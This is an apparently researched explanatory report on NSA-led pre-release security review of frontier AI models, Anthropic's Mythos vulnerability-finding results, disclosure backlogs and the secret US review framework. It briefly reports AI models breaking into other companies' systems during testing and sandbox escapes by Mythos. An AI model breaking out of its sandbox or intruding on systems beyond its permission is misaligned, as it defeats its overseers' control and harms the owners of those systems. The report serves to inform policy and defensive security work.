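# Security-agency review of frontier AI models before release, and what happens to the vulnerabilities they find

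## What is a pre-release security review, and why would a spy agency do it?

In a pre-release security review, a government body tests an artificial intelligence model before its public release. Testers examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, to find out what a hostile user could do with them. Some reviews test whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons. Since the spring of 2026, the main worry in Washington has been hacking, including how well a model finds weaknesses in software and whether it can use them to break into computer systems.

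The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers for the US government, has had the central role in pre-release security reviews since June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models hack well enough to deserve early government attention. Developers then choose whether to hand those models over before release. A spy agency is an unusual choice for this job, and both the reasons for choosing it and the objections come from the way software fails.

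### From a flaw to a fix

Suppose a company sells appointment software to hospitals. Each patient's record has a number, and patients who log in see their own record. The programmers made the software check that a visitor has logged in, but forgot to make it check that the record belongs to that visitor. This omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do something its owner did not allow. It can stay in the code for years without harming anyone.

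An exploit is working code, or a method, that takes advantage of the flaw. Here it would be a short program that logs in as an ordinary patient and then asks for other people's records. The fix, or patch, is a few lines that make the missing comparison. Those lines are quick to write, but someone has to tell the company, which has to confirm the problem, test the fix and send it out, and then every hospital has to install it. Researchers who find such a flaw usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately and publish only after a fix or an agreed delay. Even then, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and attack hospitals that have not installed it.

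A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. It is far more valuable to an intruder than an old flaw because it works even against careful targets, such as a hospital that installs every update the day it arrives. Security tools that look for known attacks also have nothing to match. Once the maker learns of the vulnerability and releases a fix, the flaw becomes less useful to criminals and spies alike as users install the update.

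### Why skill at programming brings skill at hacking

Finding the hospital flaw is ordinary debugging and takes no special knowledge of how to break into systems. Someone has to read the code, work out what it is supposed to do, notice where it does something else, and run the program to check the suspicion. The programmer can then repair the software by adding the missing check, or attack it by writing the script that copies the records.

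AI models look for vulnerabilities in much the same way. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was strikingly good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this as needed. It then either reported a bug, with a demonstration, or said it had found nothing. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made the model better at patching flaws. A developer that wants a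 model good at patching flaws therefore has trouble avoiding one that is also good at exploiting them.

There is some disagreement about how sudden the change was. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that hacking ability had risen along a trend visible for nearly two years. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence included a forecast from early 2025, in which researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in about a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos then reached 93%. The number of real flaws that AI systems found on their own had also been growing since the summer of 2024.

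In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits a "step-change" and say it was a main reason for holding the model back from general release. Carlini's team reported that in one experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier model Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

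These accounts can both be right, since Meserole's figures measure coding and finding flaws, while Anthropic's measure the later step of turning a flaw into a working exploit. But if that later ability can jump while the earlier ones improve smoothly, a reviewer cannot judge a model's danger from its programming score alone. Someone who can recognise a good exploit has to test for exploits directly.

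### The NSA's two missions

The US government employs many such people at the NSA. The NSA describes its work as signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and says it also "enables computer network operations". Signals intelligence means collecting foreign communications and other electronic signals for policymakers and the armed forces. Its cybersecurity work protects national security systems (the networks that handle classified and military business), weapons, and the companies that make them. According to an archived NSA page from 2004, intelligence and protection share the aim of giving the country an information advantage and denying one to others.

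The two halves conflict when both sides run the same software, which they usually do. Suppose American hospitals use the appointment system from the earlier example, and so does a foreign military hospital whose patients interest the NSA. An NSA analyst finds the missing check. If the agency tells the maker, American patients become safer, but the foreign hospital gets the same update. If the agency says nothing, it can still use the flaw to get into the foreign hospital's system, but every American hospital remains exposed to any criminal or foreign service that finds the flaw independently. The agency might quietly protect a few government networks, but it can't repair only its own side's copies of a commercial product.

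That choice comes up with each unfixed flaw. Officials call the competing interests "equities", and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to weigh them. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, sees the tension between offensive and defensive equities growing as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, according to the abstract Schneier posted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026).

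The NSA's offensive and defensive missions share people and tools. The agency lists "combined defense/offence operations" with government partners among the functions of its cybersecurity arm. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and holds the defensive post of National Manager for national security systems. Joshua Rudd, then the nominee for director, promised "a strategic balance between the distinct roles" in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026).

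The NSA has been experimenting with Mythos for both defence and offence, according to a *New York Times* account based on current and former officials and relayed in Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was using the model to test the defences of US military networks, and assessing how well it could spot weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

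### The civilian bodies

Some government agencies that don't spy also handle parts of this problem. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and water systems. It can issue binding directives to civilian agencies. It collects no foreign intelligence, so it lacks a spy agency's reason to leave a flaw open. But CISA has been badly weakened. By June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Trump administration had shed a third of its workforce and pushed out almost every senior career official.

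The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. It was originally the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. Its current mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a newer name. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes the federal government's wider switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Most documents on model review still use CAISI. The centre is the industry's main point of contact for testing and leads the unclassified evaluations of risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

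Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and builds its own hacking exercises for them. It has run joint evaluations with the American centre. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the NSA's counterparts in the UK have said they have access to Mythos through the institute.

### How review reached the NSA

Review began on the civilian side. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Companies were to give the Commerce Department the results of their own safety and security tests before releasing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to share the models themselves,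 signing memoranda that let the AI Safety Institute receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. President Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, calling the reporting requirement overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive. The agreements continued after the repeal, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

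The administration changed its mind because of Anthropic's model Mythos. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it would not release the model generally but would share it with selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could first find and fix flaws in important software. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that on 5 May the Commerce Department announced further testing agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the end of that week CAISI had removed the announcement from its website. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, connects the removal with a struggle between Commerce and national security officials over who should assess new models; the national cyber director wanted an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The Next Web's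 *The White House is at war with itself* identifies a third faction, the industry's allies, who wanted little review by anyone.

The first version of the order set a review period of 90 days, but Trump called off its signing hours before the ceremony. The order of 2 June 2026 cut the period to at most 30 days and kept participation voluntary, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Commerce got only a consulting role in the classified test, while the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The NSA had already set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2023, under its then director Paul Nakasone, to bring together its scattered work on AI threats, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. By August 2026, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, was telling a conference, "We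 want access to all the models", Defense One reported.

The Congressional Research Service sees this sequence as a shift from AI safety, meaning making models behave according to human values, towards security against attack. That shift helps explain why a spy agency would review models. Biden's order covered a broad range of harms, which suited a standards institute. Later, the White House mainly wanted to know how well a model can hack, and the agency that employs hackers was an obvious choice to assess that.

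### The case for using spies

VandeHei (2026) makes the strongest version of that claim in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writing that no other federal agency has both the technical skill and the staff to attack-test the top models. Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters compound at Fort Meade, Maryland. Many hold the clearances that a classified test requires, and some have spent their careers judging whether a program crash can be exploited to gain access. With CISA depleted, a comparable civilian alternative would take years to build.

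The agency also knows things that a civilian tester does not. Whether a model is dangerous depends partly on what foreign services can already do without it, and the NSA works daily to find that out. Keeping tests secret also helps, because a developer cannot train a model to pass a test the developer has never seen. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests built from known vulnerabilities can mislead, since a model may remember the answer. An agency that knows of unpublished vulnerabilities could, in principle, write better tests, though it would have to run the model somewhere the developer could not watch.

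Uren accepts that the intelligence agencies should take part in model assessment but argues that they should not own it, because it covers much more than hacking. Biological and chemical weapons, for instance, are outside the NSA's field. There is also reason to doubt that only the NSA can do the hacking part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

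A more serious worry than a mistaken grade is that an agency that benefits from unfixed flaws will get early access to models that can find thousands of them, and will keep some of those flaws for itself.

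## What have frontier models found, and what became of the findings?

That worry assumes that the models find many real flaws, and that many of those flaws stay unfixed long enough for a spy agency to use them. Most of the public evidence on both points comes from Anthropic, which has used its models to search open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read) for flaws and publishes a running count of the results. Anthropic sells these models, so its count deserves some suspicion. Outside security firms, a skeptical data company and the programmers who received the flaw reports have each checked parts of it.

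### How Mythos searched

Carlini and colleagues first had Mythos Preview score the files in each project. A file that only defined constants scored 1, while a file that processed raw data from the internet could score 5. The researchers then ran many copies of the model at once, starting with the highest-scoring files, and gave each copy a different file so that they were less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times. Another copy read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting, which removed flaws that would affect almost nobody. Human specialists checked the most serious findings before Anthropic contacted the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after an open-source program.

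Most of the published examples are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a task. A standard tool detects these errors while the program runs, so a model's false claims are easy to catch. The team reported 112 bugs found by the earlier model Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, and all of them were real. The missing permission check in the hospital software would be harder to confirm, because it causes no crash and a tool can't determine which patient should see which record. A near-perfect score on memory errors is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds of flaw.

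Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. That search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. An intelligence agency could easily afford similar searches of any program that interested it.

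### How many of the flaws were serious

By April, the human checkers had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini's team wrote that if that rate held for the rest, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws.

The model did less well on a larger sample in May. By then, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two grades. Six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

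Anthropic projected from these rates that it had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. The projection assumes that the unread reports are as good as the ones the firms read, so it may be too high if the firms started with the most alarming reports. Maintainers seem to give high severity ratings less often than the firms do. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) relays an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

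The largest count comes from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos with selected organisations. In about a month, some 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, an internet services company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't check most of these findings because, as KIberblick points out, a flaw that a company such as Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own products is never included in Anthropic's public count. A firmer result comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

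### The test on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said that in a test, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. An official made a narrower claim to the Associated Press, that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours.

Finding a vulnerability is only the first step of a break-in. The intruder must also reach the flawed program, build an exploit that works on that particular machine, and get past any other protections between the program and the secrets, and any of these steps can fail. Mythos found a flaw in the software that cloud providers use to keep their customers' systems apart, but Carlini and colleagues report that it could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. They also thought the old FFmpeg bug would be hard to exploit.

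Warner's version is still technically plausible. In other trials, the model combined four flaws into a single attack on a web browser and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a FreeBSD file server. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit by morning. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks that take an attacker many steps to get through. But the ranges are simulations rather than live classified networks, and testers who supply source code or an ordinary user's password have already done part of an intruder's work.

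The official's account is safer to rely on, and what it describes is still serious. A list of weak points in classified systems would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service. Because classified networks run a lot of commercial software, some of the same weak points probably exist in hospitals and banks.

### The view from curl

The best-documented case for scepticism is curl, a small open-source tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about AI bug reports for years, at first mostly to complain about them. In May 2026 he said that Mythos had examined curl and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of checking, the curl team confirmed only one, which was of low severity.

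An empty result from one company's model is poor evidence that a program is safe. A later community effort found 18 more vulnerabilities in curl, four of medium severity and 14 low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In late August Stenberg reported that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything else. The security company AISLE then ran its own AI system on the code and sent 29 reports, six of which became officially catalogued vulnerabilities, according to Fort (2026), *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort works for AISLE and is advertising its product, but Stenberg's posts from that week support the sequence of events.

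In November, Anthropic sent curl more findings through OSS Scanner, a free service curl had joined that scans important open-source projects and sends the results without human review. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the first email listed 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. He found that 41 of the 45 pointed to real problems, but mostly theoretical ones that no user had encountered. He wrote that if the findings stay that trivial, it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part. In an earlier tally of 34 of the reports, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were confirmed as low severity and nine were undecided. The two counts are compatible because a report can describe a genuine bug that is of no use to an attacker.

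Stenberg no longer doubts the accuracy of AI-assisted reports. His *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the switch from junk reports to "high quality chaos" to about March 2026. By October, in *ignore the slop*, he was calling AI-assisted reports "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy. He disputes their importance, but curl is an unusual test because specialists have audited it for decades and few serious flaws are likely to be left. Software that nobody has examined so closely, such as a hospital's appointment system, probably has worse ones.

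Others doubt that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that the common belief in its superiority is "just not true", and complained that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. The AISLE result fits that view for at least one program, but it isn't reassuring, because it means that the ability to find flaws is already spreading.

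Models have also kept improving at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. According to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and said it was even better at finding flaws.

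### Where the findings pile up

The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes for its open-source work follows most of the route from a suspected flaw to an installed patch. These were its figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every suspected flaw, before any checking |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Firms tried to reproduce the flaw and graded it |
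| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Includes bugs that were already known and bugs that maintainers may decline to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after review, and 3,225 sent directly, which may include false alarms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer released a fix |

Human review is the first bottleneck. Outside firms had examined only about one candidate in six. Even confirmed flaws may remain unreported. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known. Others are real bugs that Anthropic says it has not reported because it lacks the capacity. In May, 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for this reason, all of them zero-days known to Anthropic and its contractors.

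The next bottleneck is patching by maintainers. Only about one reported flaw in eight had a patch, though the share was even lower in the spring. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the figures for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. By then, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over the next five months or so, reports roughly tripled and patches rose more than sixfold.

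A much bleaker count, which has circulated in the press, comes from VulnCheck. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the public list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic's total of suspected flaws had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, while the number marked as fixed had risen by 15.

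The figure of 217 is accurate, but it counts only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick compared it with the dashboard and found that the 629 patches include those 217, plus fixes that maintainers released but the ledger didn't record. By either count, most of the reported flaws had no known patch.

The ledger's count of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise mostly shows that the company had been counting, and in many cases reporting, the same bug more than once. Repeat reports make extra work for the volunteers who have to read them. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has a weaker case here. It took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same bugs first, but the count doesn't measure how often outsiders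 find the same flaw.

VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. This is fair evidence against the more alarmist predictions. But it doesn't establish how dangerous the remaining flaws are, because the catalogue omits most flaws that are still secret and unpatched. A careful intelligence service would also try hard to keep its use of a flaw out of such a count.

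Outsiders can verify part of the ledger. When Anthropic adds a finding, it publishes a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the full report. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the report hasn't changed since the finding was added. The hash can't show whether the finding was any good, or who else had seen it before the report was published.

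### Why the fixes are slow

In May Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because most maintainers were still early in the 90 days that its disclosure policy allowed them, and because some fixed bugs without announcing it. It also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

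The curl project experienced that overload in one October week, when it received about ten new vulnerability reports a day from all sources. Stenberg spent most of the week sorting them, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. His team then decided to handle all low and medium reports in public and keep only high and critical ones private. This saves effort and lets people outside the team help, but it also shows minor flaws to attackers before a fix exists.

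Organisations fix vulnerabilities much faster in code they control. Anthropic reported that companies using the less powerful Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to persuade volunteers to make the fixes. Carefully verifying each finding before reporting it also seems to help, though nobody has shown that this works for tens of thousands of reports. KIberblick's publisher does this in its own small AI search, and maintainers have fixed the vulnerabilities in 80% of its 120 reports.

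OSS Scanner sends willing projects reports that have not had human review, which Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* calls an "optional fast track". This removes Anthropic's review bottleneck by asking maintainers to do the checking, so it suits projects with time to spare. Anthropic says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports.

From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will also give maintainers less time before it publishes a flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the limit from 90 days to 30 for high or critical flaws and 45 for all others. Anthropic argues that flaws no longer stay private for months because other people's models are increasingly likely to find them too. It will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and the new limits don't cover unreviewed findings from OSS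 Scanner. Serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline get 30 more days. If maintainers don't patch faster, Anthropic will publish serious flaws that still have no fix.

Even the count of 629 patches overstates how much safer users are. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean users have widely installed it. The dashboard doesn't report installations. A hospital that updates its appointment system twice a year could stay exposed for months after a flaw is counted as patched.

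### Gold Eagle

The US government has its own AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle. A clearinghouse here is a central point that collects reports of flaws from many sources and passes them to people who can act on them.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, a clearinghouse could help sort findings before they reach maintainers. Several companies now scan the same popular programs, so a shared list could spare a maintainer from reading four reports of the same bug. Shared reviewers could check the unreviewed candidates and send out the dangerous ones first. But maintainers already have reports of thousands of flaws with no known patch. Delivering findings faster would add to that backlog unless the clearinghouse also provided money or programmers to write patches.

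A clearinghouse would also gather unfixed flaws from many companies into one list. Anyone who could read the list before the flaws were patched would know where a great deal of software was weak, and a government that also breaks into foreign computers could use that knowledge to do so. Whether software makers and AI companies should trust a clearinghouse therefore depends heavily on who can see its list and what the rules allow them to do with it.

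## What does the US review consist of?

The executive order that led to Gold Eagle also set up the review of models before release, in its third section, which is a few hundred words long. Officials then wrote a framework for carrying out the review but have kept it secret, so most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on meetings at the White House.

### The steps in the order

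Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the process. The Department of War was to act through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security through the head of CISA.

The agencies' first job was to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack, and to choose a threshold. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for developers, this could mark a move away from the government's earlier thresholds, which were based on computing power. A company can tell before training whether a computing-power threshold will apply, because it knows how much it plans to use, but it can't work out its own score on a secret test. The agencies may share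 their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but they don't have to.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. None of them has a veto. The Commerce Department isn't among those consulted for this decision. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether "the determination" means setting the threshold or judging a particular model, because the sentence before it is about the threshold. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) treats it as the power to designate models, but the director controls which models count under either reading.

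The remaining steps are up to the developer, who may ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, such as infrastructure operators, which get the model early to strengthen their own defences. The order requires "appropriate" protection for the developer's secrets but doesn't specify whether access means a copy of the model or a connection to the developer's computers.

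Section 3 ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but that clause limits only section 3. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export restrictions against two Anthropic models. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to challenge the decision in court.

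### When the 30 days run

The review lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which can be much earlier than its public release. Press accounts often incorrectly describe the 30 days as coming before public release, including the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

A hypothetical company plans to give its new model, Heron, to trusted partners on 31 March and to the public on 30 April. In February it asks the government whether Heron is covered. Officials run the classified test, and the NSA's director decides that it is. Government testers can then have access from 1 March. During March the company and the officials agree on the partners, who might include the maker of the hospital appointment software from the earlier example. The partners get Heron on 31 March and start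 looking for flaws in their own products. By the time the public gets it, the government has had access for 60 days. If the review worked as the press usually describes it, government access would have begun on 31 March, the same day as the partners'.

The order leaves parts of this timeline open. Someone has to test Heron in February, before the access period starts, but the order's confidentiality and security conditions apply only to that period. Thirty days is a maximum, so the company could offer only three days. The order sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and public release, and a company that skipped the partner stage would have no clear date to count back from.

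Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws within a month, which is much too short a time to fix them all. In Heron's case, most of the repairs would have to come after 31 March, when the government had already had a month to search the same software.

### The draft that Trump didn't sign

The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have allowed up to 90 days for review. Government access to Heron could have begun on 31 December, four months before its public release. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm.

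Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order "because I didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it might make it harder for American AI companies to compete with China (CyberScoop, *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, 2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. A 90-day wait would set back a company whose best model might be only a few months ahead of its rivals.

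Apart from the shorter period, the only notable change BGR found was the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the chain of consultation. In the May draft, consultation went straight to the director of NIST, which is part of Commerce. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry. In Cooksey's view, Sacks won the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". That seems right about how the review works, because the government still set the standard and helped choose the partners. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer would care a great deal about losing one month rather than three.

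### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, relaying reporting by Politico, says they sent their feedback jointly. The companies wanted to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different groups different versions of a product and compares the results. If those groups include ordinary customers, some could use a new model before its review ends. It isn't public whether the framework prevents this.

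On 4 August the White House held staff-level meetings to go through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the week before to discuss the tests and the company's coming models, according to *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (Rozen, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing.

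Axios gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, based on sources who had heard about the meetings. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Unlike the order, this definition excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. But it could be broader in the risks it covers, because the order's threshold concerns only hacking, whereas "national security risks" could include biological weapons.

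According to the same sources, during the 30 days reviewers would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. The government encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. This makes the test results more relevant to the product people will use, but leaves less time to change the model if the results are bad.

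The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune, but the White House announced no agreements. Defense One reported that later that month the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Companies with less advanced models were likely to be left out, and those not invited did not know what was in the framework.

### What has become public since

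The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026). By then, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first release was 132 pages from the White House science office. Marcus (2026) found almost everything of substance blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

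On 30 October the national cyber director's office refused to hand over any of the 30 further records it had found. It gave the plaintiffs an index instead, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The index lists a seven-page document dated 31 July, called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office withheld it partly on national security grounds, although the order required secrecy only for the benchmark. The record the government cites on the framework's legal authority is a draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump called off the signing. By early December there was no sign that the framework had been published, and VandeHei was comparing the NSA's dealings with AI companies to "a secret regulatory regime".

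The index lists 28 records, nearly all emails, dated from 25 June to 17 September, in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners they had cleared for early access to a covered model. The names came from confidential customer lists that had gone to the cyber director's office. It seems that companies proposed names and the government cleared some or all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these choices themselves, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

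These records also show that the selection of partners began before the framework existed. The first, an email, is dated the day before OpenAI announced that only customers the administration had approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The timing suggests that the email concerned GPT-5.6 but doesn't prove it, because the index doesn't name any models.

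### Where CAISI fits in

Section 3 does not replace the testing agreements that CAISI made with five developers in 2024 and May 2026. These agreements have no hacking threshold, so the government could still test a model that is poor at hacking but good at biology. The two agreements from 2024 also continue to apply after a model's public release, while the order's 30-day period ends when the partners get access.

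A developer may therefore face two reviews of the same model. The company behind Heron could send it to CAISI under a standing agreement and separately ask the NSA whether it is covered. How the agencies divide the work is uncertain. In August, Campus Technology reported that the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* describes the May agreements as an early version of the arrangement the framework formalises, and says the head of the US testing body had resigned after three months.

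CAISI was doing more than its minor role in the order suggests. In late June, OpenAI reportedly agreed to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models until CAISI's tests cleared them for public use (Aspen Digital, 2026). The work may have gone to CAISI because the classified benchmark wasn't due until August. Hale (2026) reported that month, in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, that the White House was also pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

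A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier testing by intelligence agencies and others had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. Under the draft order, the official said, the government felt ready to test the models alone. That would make the results more independent of the developer, and the developer would see less of what the testers did.

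### What the review can miss

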